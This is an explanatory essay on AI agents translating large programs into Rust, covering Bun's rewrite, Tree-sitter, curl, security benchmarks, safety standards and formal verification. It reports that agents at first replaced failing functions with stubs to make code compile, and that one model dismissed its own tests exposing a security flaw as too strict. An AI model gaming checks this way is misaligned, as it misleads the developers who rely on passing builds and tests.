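Agents handled these errors one crate at a time. The compiler ran once per crate, and the agents received its messages sorted by file. When told to make the crates compile, they at first replaced failing functions with stubs, a shortcut that the repair loops in research tools also allow. They also wrote long comments to justify awkward workarounds. Jarred told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing both within hours.

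The first program that compiled crashed as soon as it started. The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged against the Rust version. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. On Linux, the finished version passed 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Jarred confirmed that the tests ran and that the agents had not deleted or skipped any.

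The translation added more than a million lines to the project. He read much of it, though not all, alongside the Zig code. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and changed their instructions when they weren't. When he found bad code, he usually corrected the procedure that produced it and let the agents redo the work.

The compiler still doesn't check all of the result. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks are a single line that uses a pointer from C++ or calls a C library, and Bun will always need some of them. Others remain because Jarred wanted the Rust to resemble the Zig closely so that his team would recognise it. He planned to make it more natural later.

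### Mistakes that passed every test

Jarred lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Bun's developers have fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages and does something different, as in this simplified example:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result, all inside a `debug_assert!`. The equivalent line in Zig adds the file in every build, but Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!`, including the call inside it, from the version that users receive. The file was therefore never added in that version, and automatic page reloading broke for some projects. Developers would not have been able to reproduce the problem in a debug build.

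Two more regressions were of this kind:

| Operation | In Zig | In Rust | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading bytes in pairs when their number is odd | Ignored the last byte | Panicked | Bun crashed on some text files |
| Replacing colour markers in messages | Before inserting the text | After inserting it, so the text could change too | A package called `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

Another regression came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. The Zig code calculated the size of a block of memory as 2,048 entries, but an agent wrote 64, marked in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. Neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught it. The maximum number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

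The smaller block also exposed a bug that the agents had copied from Zig, an access one place past the end of an array. On Linux and macOS, the released Zig version would have written to memory it didn't own, while the Rust version panicked. Either version could crash, but the Rust crash is predictable and gives an attacker much less to work with.

None of the regressions that Jarred describes in detail involves ownership or borrowing. This is some evidence that the lifetime table and the borrow checker helped, though unsafe code may still contain undiscovered mistakes of this kind. The rewrite also fixed bugs, including a leak of about 3 MB of memory every time a program used Bun to bundle its code. After bundling 2,000 times, the old version occupied 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. An earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig had stalled, partly because Zig has no automatic cleanup.

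### After the merge

Jarred merged the Rust code into the main project at the end of the 11 days. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began using the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed program. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced the stable release in *Bun 1.4* on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge.

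Some users lost patience before the release. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists the release dates that Jarred announced and missed, beginning with July 7. Shortly before the release, he counted more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes waiting for a decision). In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 changes to the project and Jarred had made 790. If that ratio is typical, people have read only a small part of the changes made to Bun since the rewrite.

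Piirainen also argues that the unsafe blocks show the rewrite failed to deliver memory safety. Their number is weak evidence for that, since most are single lines at the boundary with C and C++. His better argument draws on a remark by Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, who thought Bun's code was already careless before AI was involved. Nobody tried putting equal effort into cleaning up the Zig code, which might have removed many of the same bugs.

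Bun has continued to publish releases since the rewrite. On October 10, Sumner (2026) reported fixes for 166 issues in *Bun v1.4.3*. Bun's developers also fixed issues steadily before the rewrite, so we can't judge from this number whether the Rust version is more reliable.

### A narrower Tree-sitter

ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its structure, depends on a C library called Tree-sitter to turn each file into a syntax tree. Its developer had wanted to rewrite the library for years and considered it far too much work for one person. After Bun and other projects attempted AI-assisted rewrites, he had ChatGPT translate Tree-sitter's core into Rust.

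The first version was meant only to behave like the C code, which was checked using Tree-sitter's existing tests. Optimisation came later. One round produced fast but unreadable code, and at one stage a faster parser made ast-grep slower overall. The finished core parses about 30% faster than the C, and ast-grep uses 22% less processor time for a typical task, with identical output. It also needs 30% more memory.

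The Rust core deliberately omits parts of Tree-sitter. It can't update an existing tree after each keystroke, a feature that text editors use but ast-grep doesn't need. It also can't load grammars in the WebAssembly format. Dropping features makes translation and optimisation easier, so the speed figures don't compare equivalent programs.

Pointers also limited this rewrite. Tree-sitter's parsers for individual languages are generated code that depends on the C library's data layout, and the developer wanted them all to keep working. The Rust core therefore still contains many raw pointers and unsafe blocks, like the libraries in ACTOR's benchmark that had to be callable from C.

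### Stenberg's objection

In 2026, people outside the curl project produced at least two AI-assisted Rust rewrites of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg, is unimpressed. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026), he argues that writing code once was never the hard part of software. The models had trained on curl's source for years and had its documentation and thousands of tests to work from, so they only had to convert the code and polish it until the tests passed.

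The other cases support his view of the conditions for success. Bun, giflib and Tree-sitter are all public projects whose code the models had probably seen, and Bun and Tree-sitter had extensive tests. A company with private C code and few tests would have neither advantage. The giflib case suggests that the old program can partly make up for missing tests, because the new program's output can be checked against the old program's. This works well for a library that turns one file into one picture, but it would be harder for curl, whose behaviour also depends on the server.

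Stenberg's second argument is that a rewrite has to be kept up to date. In one of the rewrites, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. Over the same weeks, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, including a few vulnerabilities, and the rewrites have none of those fixes. The gap grows by about 11 changes a day. Stenberg concedes that a rewrite's maintainers could have a model translate each change as it arrives, but someone would have to keep doing it.

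This argument is strongest against rewrites by outsiders. The curl rewrites have to compete with a project that is still improving and whose users have no pressing reason to leave. Bun's own developers rewrote it and abandoned the Zig version, so they have no second project to keep up with. Google replaced a library in its own systems and can decide which later changes to adopt.

He also doubts that Rust would help curl much. He thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. That is far below the 70% that Microsoft estimated for its own code. However, his count gives all flaws equal weight, and memory errors are often among the most severe.

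The other 67 would have survived a faithful translation. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) also warn in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that old bugs can return in rewrites like those of SafeLibs, a project in which agents reimplemented 24 widely used C libraries in Rust.

### The attempts that nobody publishes

These reports show that agents can move a large program to Rust and that the result can run on a great many computers. Bun's 11-day rewrite would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. One of the curl rewrites reportedly cost $8,600, less than 5 cents per line of C. Neither figure includes people's time, and only Bun's rewrite has since been proven in wide use.

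Jarred estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year. Comparing that estimate with the 11 days before the merge slightly overstates the agents' advantage, because the human figure is a guess about work that never happened and the 11 days exclude the 14 weeks that followed.

The reports can't show how often such attempts fail, because developers who give up after a week rarely write about it, and a company has even less reason to publicise a failed rewrite of its own product. A handful of published successes could come from ten attempts or a thousand. Stenberg heard of the curl rewrites only because people sent him links, and he assumes there are others he hasn't seen.

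Failed rewrites by human programmers are easier to find. Maćkowski and Grzelak (2026) searched for them in *Rewriting in Rust* and name three projects that ran into serious trouble, including an attempt to build the Rust library hyper into curl. They recommend adding Rust to a program gradually. Jarred rejected that approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the two languages. The browser project Ladybird used AI more cautiously. According to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*, its developers moved a single component to Rust using hundreds of small prompts and stopped often to clean up.

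Estimating a failure rate would require choosing the programs before the work begins and publishing every result. DARPA's trial on libgit2 came closer to this than any of the company reports. In that trial, only one of six tools produced a nearly correct translation.

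## What a successful compile does not show where failures do harm

A compile error doesn't harm a program's users, because the program can't run until someone fixes the error. A translation that compiles but behaves differently from the original C is more dangerous, because people may not notice the difference until the software is controlling a car or an infusion pump.

Wrong pointer types are only one source of such differences. The C function below averages two sensor readings of one byte each, and the Rust version copies it as closely as possible:

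```c
uint8_t mean(uint8_t a, uint8_t b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

```rust
fn mean(a: u8, b: u8) -> u8 { (a + b) / 2 }
```

For readings of 200 and 100, the C function returns 150. C converts small integers to a larger type before adding them, so the sum of 300 fits. The Rust version adds the readings as bytes, which can hold at most 255. A debug build panics on this addition. In a release build with the default settings, the sum wraps to 44 and the function returns 22. The compiler accepts the Rust version without a warning, and a test with two readings below 128 would pass.

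### What the Rust compiler guarantees

Safe Rust has no undefined behaviour, as long as the unsafe code it relies on is correct and the compiler itself works properly. The compiler enforces part of this guarantee before the program runs and inserts run-time checks for the rest. Many other faults remain possible:

| Fault | What happens in safe Rust |
|---|---|
| Use of freed memory | The program doesn't compile |
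| One thread changes data while another uses it, without coordination | The program doesn't compile |
| Access past the end of an array | The program panics |
| Integer overflow | Debug builds panic, and release builds wrap round by default |
| Two threads wait for each other's locks | The program hangs |
| A wrong formula or a missing check | The program runs and gives a wrong result |

By default, a panic ends the thread in which it occurs, and a panic in the main thread ends the program. For a web service, that is usually better than corrupted memory, because the service can restart. But an attacker who can trigger the panic repeatedly can keep the service down, and stopping a machine that has to keep running may itself be dangerous.

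Rust programs for small devices without an operating system must include a panic handler, which determines what the device does after a panic, such as restarting or switching to a safe state. The C original often has no equivalent for the translator to copy, because C code usually keeps running after a mistake that would make Rust panic. Developers can turn on overflow checks in release builds. The function above would then panic instead of returning 22, but it still wouldn't return 150.

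Rust's memory safety guarantee depends on every unsafe block in the program being correct. If one of them writes to the wrong address, it can corrupt data that belongs to safe code, and the failure may appear far from the mistake. Translated libraries that C programs call, like many of ACTOR's, can't avoid unsafe blocks.

When a C program has undefined behaviour, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, the translator has no correct result to preserve. Undefined behaviour caused some of ACTOR's failures. The compiled C program still did something in such cases, perhaps for twenty years, and other equipment may now rely on it. Someone has to decide what the Rust program should do in those cases.

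### Security flaws in code that works

Many security flaws are silent in this way, because the program fails only when an attacker sends unusual input. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each flaw, from single functions up to thousands of lines, and had an agent rebuild it from a description that never mentioned security. One set of hidden tests then checked whether the code worked, and another repeated the attack.

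Six agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points out that the best-known benchmarks for correctness, such as SWE-bench, don't check quality, so a high score doesn't rule out such flaws.

The tasks cover seven languages, including C and C++ but not Rust. The results by type of weakness still suggest how much Rust would help. These are averages over the six agents:

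| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Handling of files and paths | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection (the program runs input as a command) | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (loading data creates unwanted objects) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Checking of input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Request forgery (a server contacts an address the attacker chose) | 7 | 2.4% |
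| Exposure of private information | 8 | 0.7% |

Safe Rust would turn most flaws in the first row into compile errors or panics, but the agents already did best on those flaws. They did worst on flaws where the defence is an unwritten policy, such as which data a reply may contain. The Rust compiler has no information about such policies either.

These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers favoured difficult vulnerabilities and based each task on a place where a real project had made a mistake. Translation is also a different job, since the C source shows the model which checks exist.

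However, the source also contains the flaws. Agents that filled a gap in existing code wrote code that was no more secure than that of agents that rebuilt a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues suspect that the surrounding code led them back to the vulnerable design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) also examines how insecure surrounding code influences new code. A translator is more exposed to this influence because its input includes the vulnerable function itself.

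Asking for secure code helps some models much more than others. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to each task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only about one percentage point. Even with the added sentence, every model they retested failed more than half of the tasks. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) found that a model can state the security requirements for a program and still write code that doesn't meet them. It also cites an older experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed their code was more secure.

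### Experiments with code for cars

Some research on model-written code for vehicles is very small in scale. In *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), a language model wrote a function for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The researchers generated the function three times and ran each version in a simulation where the car ahead behaved randomly. All three versions kept a gap of about 10 metres and stayed within the braking limit of 5 m/s².

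Three functions in a simulation can't show how often such code would fail on the road. The test also doesn't check whether the requirements are right. Whether 10 metres is enough depends on the car's speed, and code that meets a wrong requirement will still pass.

Developers in the automotive industry usually run generated code in simulation first, according to *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), to measure processor load, memory use and delays. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes an earlier check. A model reads the source code and lists the events it causes in the vehicle, and the workflow verifies their order before the code reaches a test platform. If the model misreads the code, though, the workflow checks an inaccurate list.

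### What safety standards ask of code and tools

Three standards apply to much of the software that can injure people when it fails. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including those in factories. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. All three grade software by the harm a failure could cause. In cars, the grades run from ASIL A to ASIL D. Higher grades require more evidence, and a successful compile is a small part of it.

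Developers have to link each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A language model usually starts from the C code, which may have no written requirements. If requirements do exist, a translation that keeps the C program's functions can also keep most of the links. But good Rust often needs different function signatures, as Li and colleagues' user study showed, and in a certified program someone would have to review the links for each changed function. A translation that is easy to certify may therefore be less natural Rust.

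The tests also have to exercise the whole program. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C asks developers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here is a decision with two conditions:

```rust
if on_ground && throttle_idle { deploy_reversers(); }
```

Three tests are enough for this line, one in which both conditions hold and two that each make a different condition false. A language model can write many such tests. Existing C tests often fall far short of this standard, as the coverage figures for CRUST-Bench showed.

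At the higher grades, someone other than the author has to check parts of the work. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute, because it may well make the same mistakes about what the C code means.

The standards also have rules for tools. ISO 26262 classifies tools by how their mistakes could affect the product and how likely developers are to catch them. IEC 61508 puts tools in its strictest class if their output becomes part of the program. To qualify such a tool, its users or vendor must describe what it should do and show that it does so. This is hard to do for a language model, because it may answer the same request differently each time and the vendor may replace it within months.

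Developers can avoid this problem under DO-178C, because a tool needs qualification only if they rely on its output without verifying it. They can treat the model's Rust as a draft and verify it as they would a colleague's code. The model then saves them the work of writing the code but not of verifying it, which is usually more work for the most critical software.

Rust is becoming easier to use under these standards. In 2023, the certification company TÜV SÜD qualified Ferrocene, a version of the Rust compiler, for ISO 26262 and IEC 61508. MISRA, whose coding rules for C are widely used in the car industry, published guidance in 2025 on how those rules apply to Rust. A qualified compiler gives developers reason to trust that the machine code matches the Rust source, but it provides no evidence that the source was translated correctly from C.

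### Comparing C and Rust symbolically

Several kinds of check can provide such evidence. They differ in the inputs they cover and in what they compare the Rust program with:

| Check | Inputs covered | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Those that someone chose | Expected results |
| Differential fuzzing | Those that the fuzzer generated | The C program |
| Symbolic comparison | All inputs, up to limits on size or loops | The C program |
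| Machine-checked proof | All inputs that the proved statement covers | A written specification |

Symbolic execution runs a function on an unknown value `x` instead of a particular number. At each `if`, the tool follows both branches, and it produces a formula for the result of each path. If the formulas for the C and Rust functions are the same, the functions give the same result for every `x` the tool considered.

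*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) applied this method to five C programs of 287 to 3,039 lines, containing 176 functions. GPT-4o's translations compiled for 158 of them (89.8%). The compiled functions produced 328 results, counting both return values and data written through pointers. Of these, 237 (72%) matched the C exactly.

One of the mismatches that Bai and Palit describe comes from libcsv, a library for reading tables. The C function sets the size of a memory block, and GPT-4o translated its only statement like this:

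```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;
```

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 { p.blk_size = size; }
```

The C code checks that `p` isn't null. In the Rust version, `p` is a `&mut` reference, which can't be null, so the translation should have dropped the check. GPT-4o instead applied it to the size field, so if the size starts at 0, the function can never change it. The model chose a suitable pointer type but mistranslated the code that depended on the old one, an error the compiler doesn't detect.

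Another bug was in u8c, a library for decoding text. Given the invalid bytes C2 41, the C function returns −1 and outputs the first byte, C2. The Rust version also returned −1 but output 02, a half-decoded value, because one line was missing. The library's tests check only that the function returns −1. Across translations by four models, the original tests for libcsv and u8c could detect only one of the bugs that the symbolic comparison found.

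The method can also raise false alarms. Bai and Palit compare the shapes of the formulas instead of proving them equal, so two ways of writing the same calculation may count as different. Of the reported differences, 85.7% were real faults for libcsv and 88.2% for u8c. A memory error in the C program also shows up as a difference, even if the Rust version handles the case correctly.

Symbolic execution covers every input in principle, but the tool gave slices a fixed length of 100, followed nested pointers at most ten levels deep, and stopped after three hours. Between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions ran, depending on the program and the model. The largest program has only 3,039 lines but took about 15 hours on eight processor cores. The tool can check only functions that compile, so it could not check the 10% that did not compile.

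### From random tests to full verification

Vert, one of the tools that failed in Li and colleagues' user study, applies three checks in order of strength. *VERT* (2024) explains that the tool first compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a simple low-level format, and converts that to Rust by fixed rules. The outcome is almost unreadable, but it preserves the original's behaviour and serves as a reference for the model's translation. These are the results for 520 C programs, nearly all of them solutions to programming contests, with the model Claude 2:

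| Stage | Programs that passed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 339 | Rust's rules |
| Random testing | 209 | Inputs generated within two minutes |
| Bounded verification | 193 | Every path up to a fixed number of loop passes |
| Full verification | 15 | Every path, for all inputs that the test program can generate |

Of the 339 programs that compiled, 130 (38%) failed random testing. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so newer models would do better on programs this simple. The steep drop at the last stage is due more to the verifier, which copies out each loop as many times as the loop can run. It often can't finish doing this for loops over the input, and each stage had only two minutes.

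Bounded verification that examines up to ten passes through a loop won't find a mistake that first appears on the eleventh. A translated message parser could therefore pass the check and still fail on longer messages.

Pointers made every stage harder. Of the translations of 14 short C programs chosen for their pointers, seven passed random testing and two passed bounded verification. The researchers then tried another verifier, Verus, writing the proofs by hand. A 15-line function that reads a number from text needed 92 lines of specification and proof. At that rate, few projects could spare the effort to verify a whole program.

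### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test can show that a particular input doesn't crash the program. The researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs.

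EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq confirmed each proof, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning would not have passed. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total and hundreds of bugs that Claude found and fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML.

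The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors with a fixed amount of memory, and it relies on a model of how Linux behaves. It doesn't cover dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) or faulty hardware, and it covers only the parts of a library that the chosen tests call. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof is about the corrected version, so people who still run the old one don't benefit.

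The proof also does not show that a library gives the right answers. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would still have the proven property. Safe Rust's guarantee is similar in this respect, but it is weaker in one way because safe Rust permits panics, while the proof rules out crashes.

This makes proof a possible alternative to translation. The owner of an old C library could use a model to prove that it is free of memory errors and leave the source code almost unchanged. Because these proofs concern the compiled program, nobody has to trust the compiler. But each proof applies to only one compiled version, so someone has to produce a new proof after a change to the code. The Rust compiler repeats its checks every time a developer builds the program, which takes almost no time or effort.

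The choice of processor also matters, since most servers and laptops don't use RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for the far more common x86 processors, and describes their instruction set as notably harder to model.

Proofs can also cover what a program computes. In the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs through both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. All the differences were known edge cases, but they show why tests remain useful after a proof.

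### Misunderstandings that checks can share

Supporters of automatic checking argue that the model's unreliability doesn't matter. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code. If the model produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The Rust compiler similarly rejects safe code that breaks its memory-safety rules, and Bun's rewrite shows how far agents can get with a strict compiler and a large set of tests.

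This argument is convincing for the step from a specification to a proof, but someone also has to write the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) see that as the main difficulty now that proofs are easy to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, but Keles (2026) reaches a similar view in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved and the parts they assumed without proof.

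Two recent cases support this advice. Symbolic Software (2026) reported that, since August 2024, the specification for part of Cryspen's Rust encryption library had described a different function from the one in the official standard. The project's settings also made the proof checker skip the proof that the code matched this specification, although a status page listed the part as verified. This is one side's account of a public dispute. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime system of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime system.

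Tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes them. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports archives. It wrote a test program with 33 checks and used it to find and fix a fault in handling damaged archives. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it loaded the files in a way that let an attacker create objects inside the program. The security experts who reviewed failed attempts also found cases where Kimi-K3's own tests exposed a security problem and the model dismissed the test as too strict.

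A different model may avoid a mistake the first one made. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both loaded the archive files safely. Over the whole benchmark, at least one of the six models produced working and secure code for 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. None of the six did so for the other 252 tasks, so using all six would not have been enough.

Translation has an advantage here over writing new code because the C program is a standard that the model didn't write. Comparing the Rust version with it can expose a misreading even if the model's own tests repeat that misreading, but it won't reveal mistakes copied from the C. Logic bugs are especially hard to find because they break rules that are often only implicit, and they rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways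 of searching for them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best.
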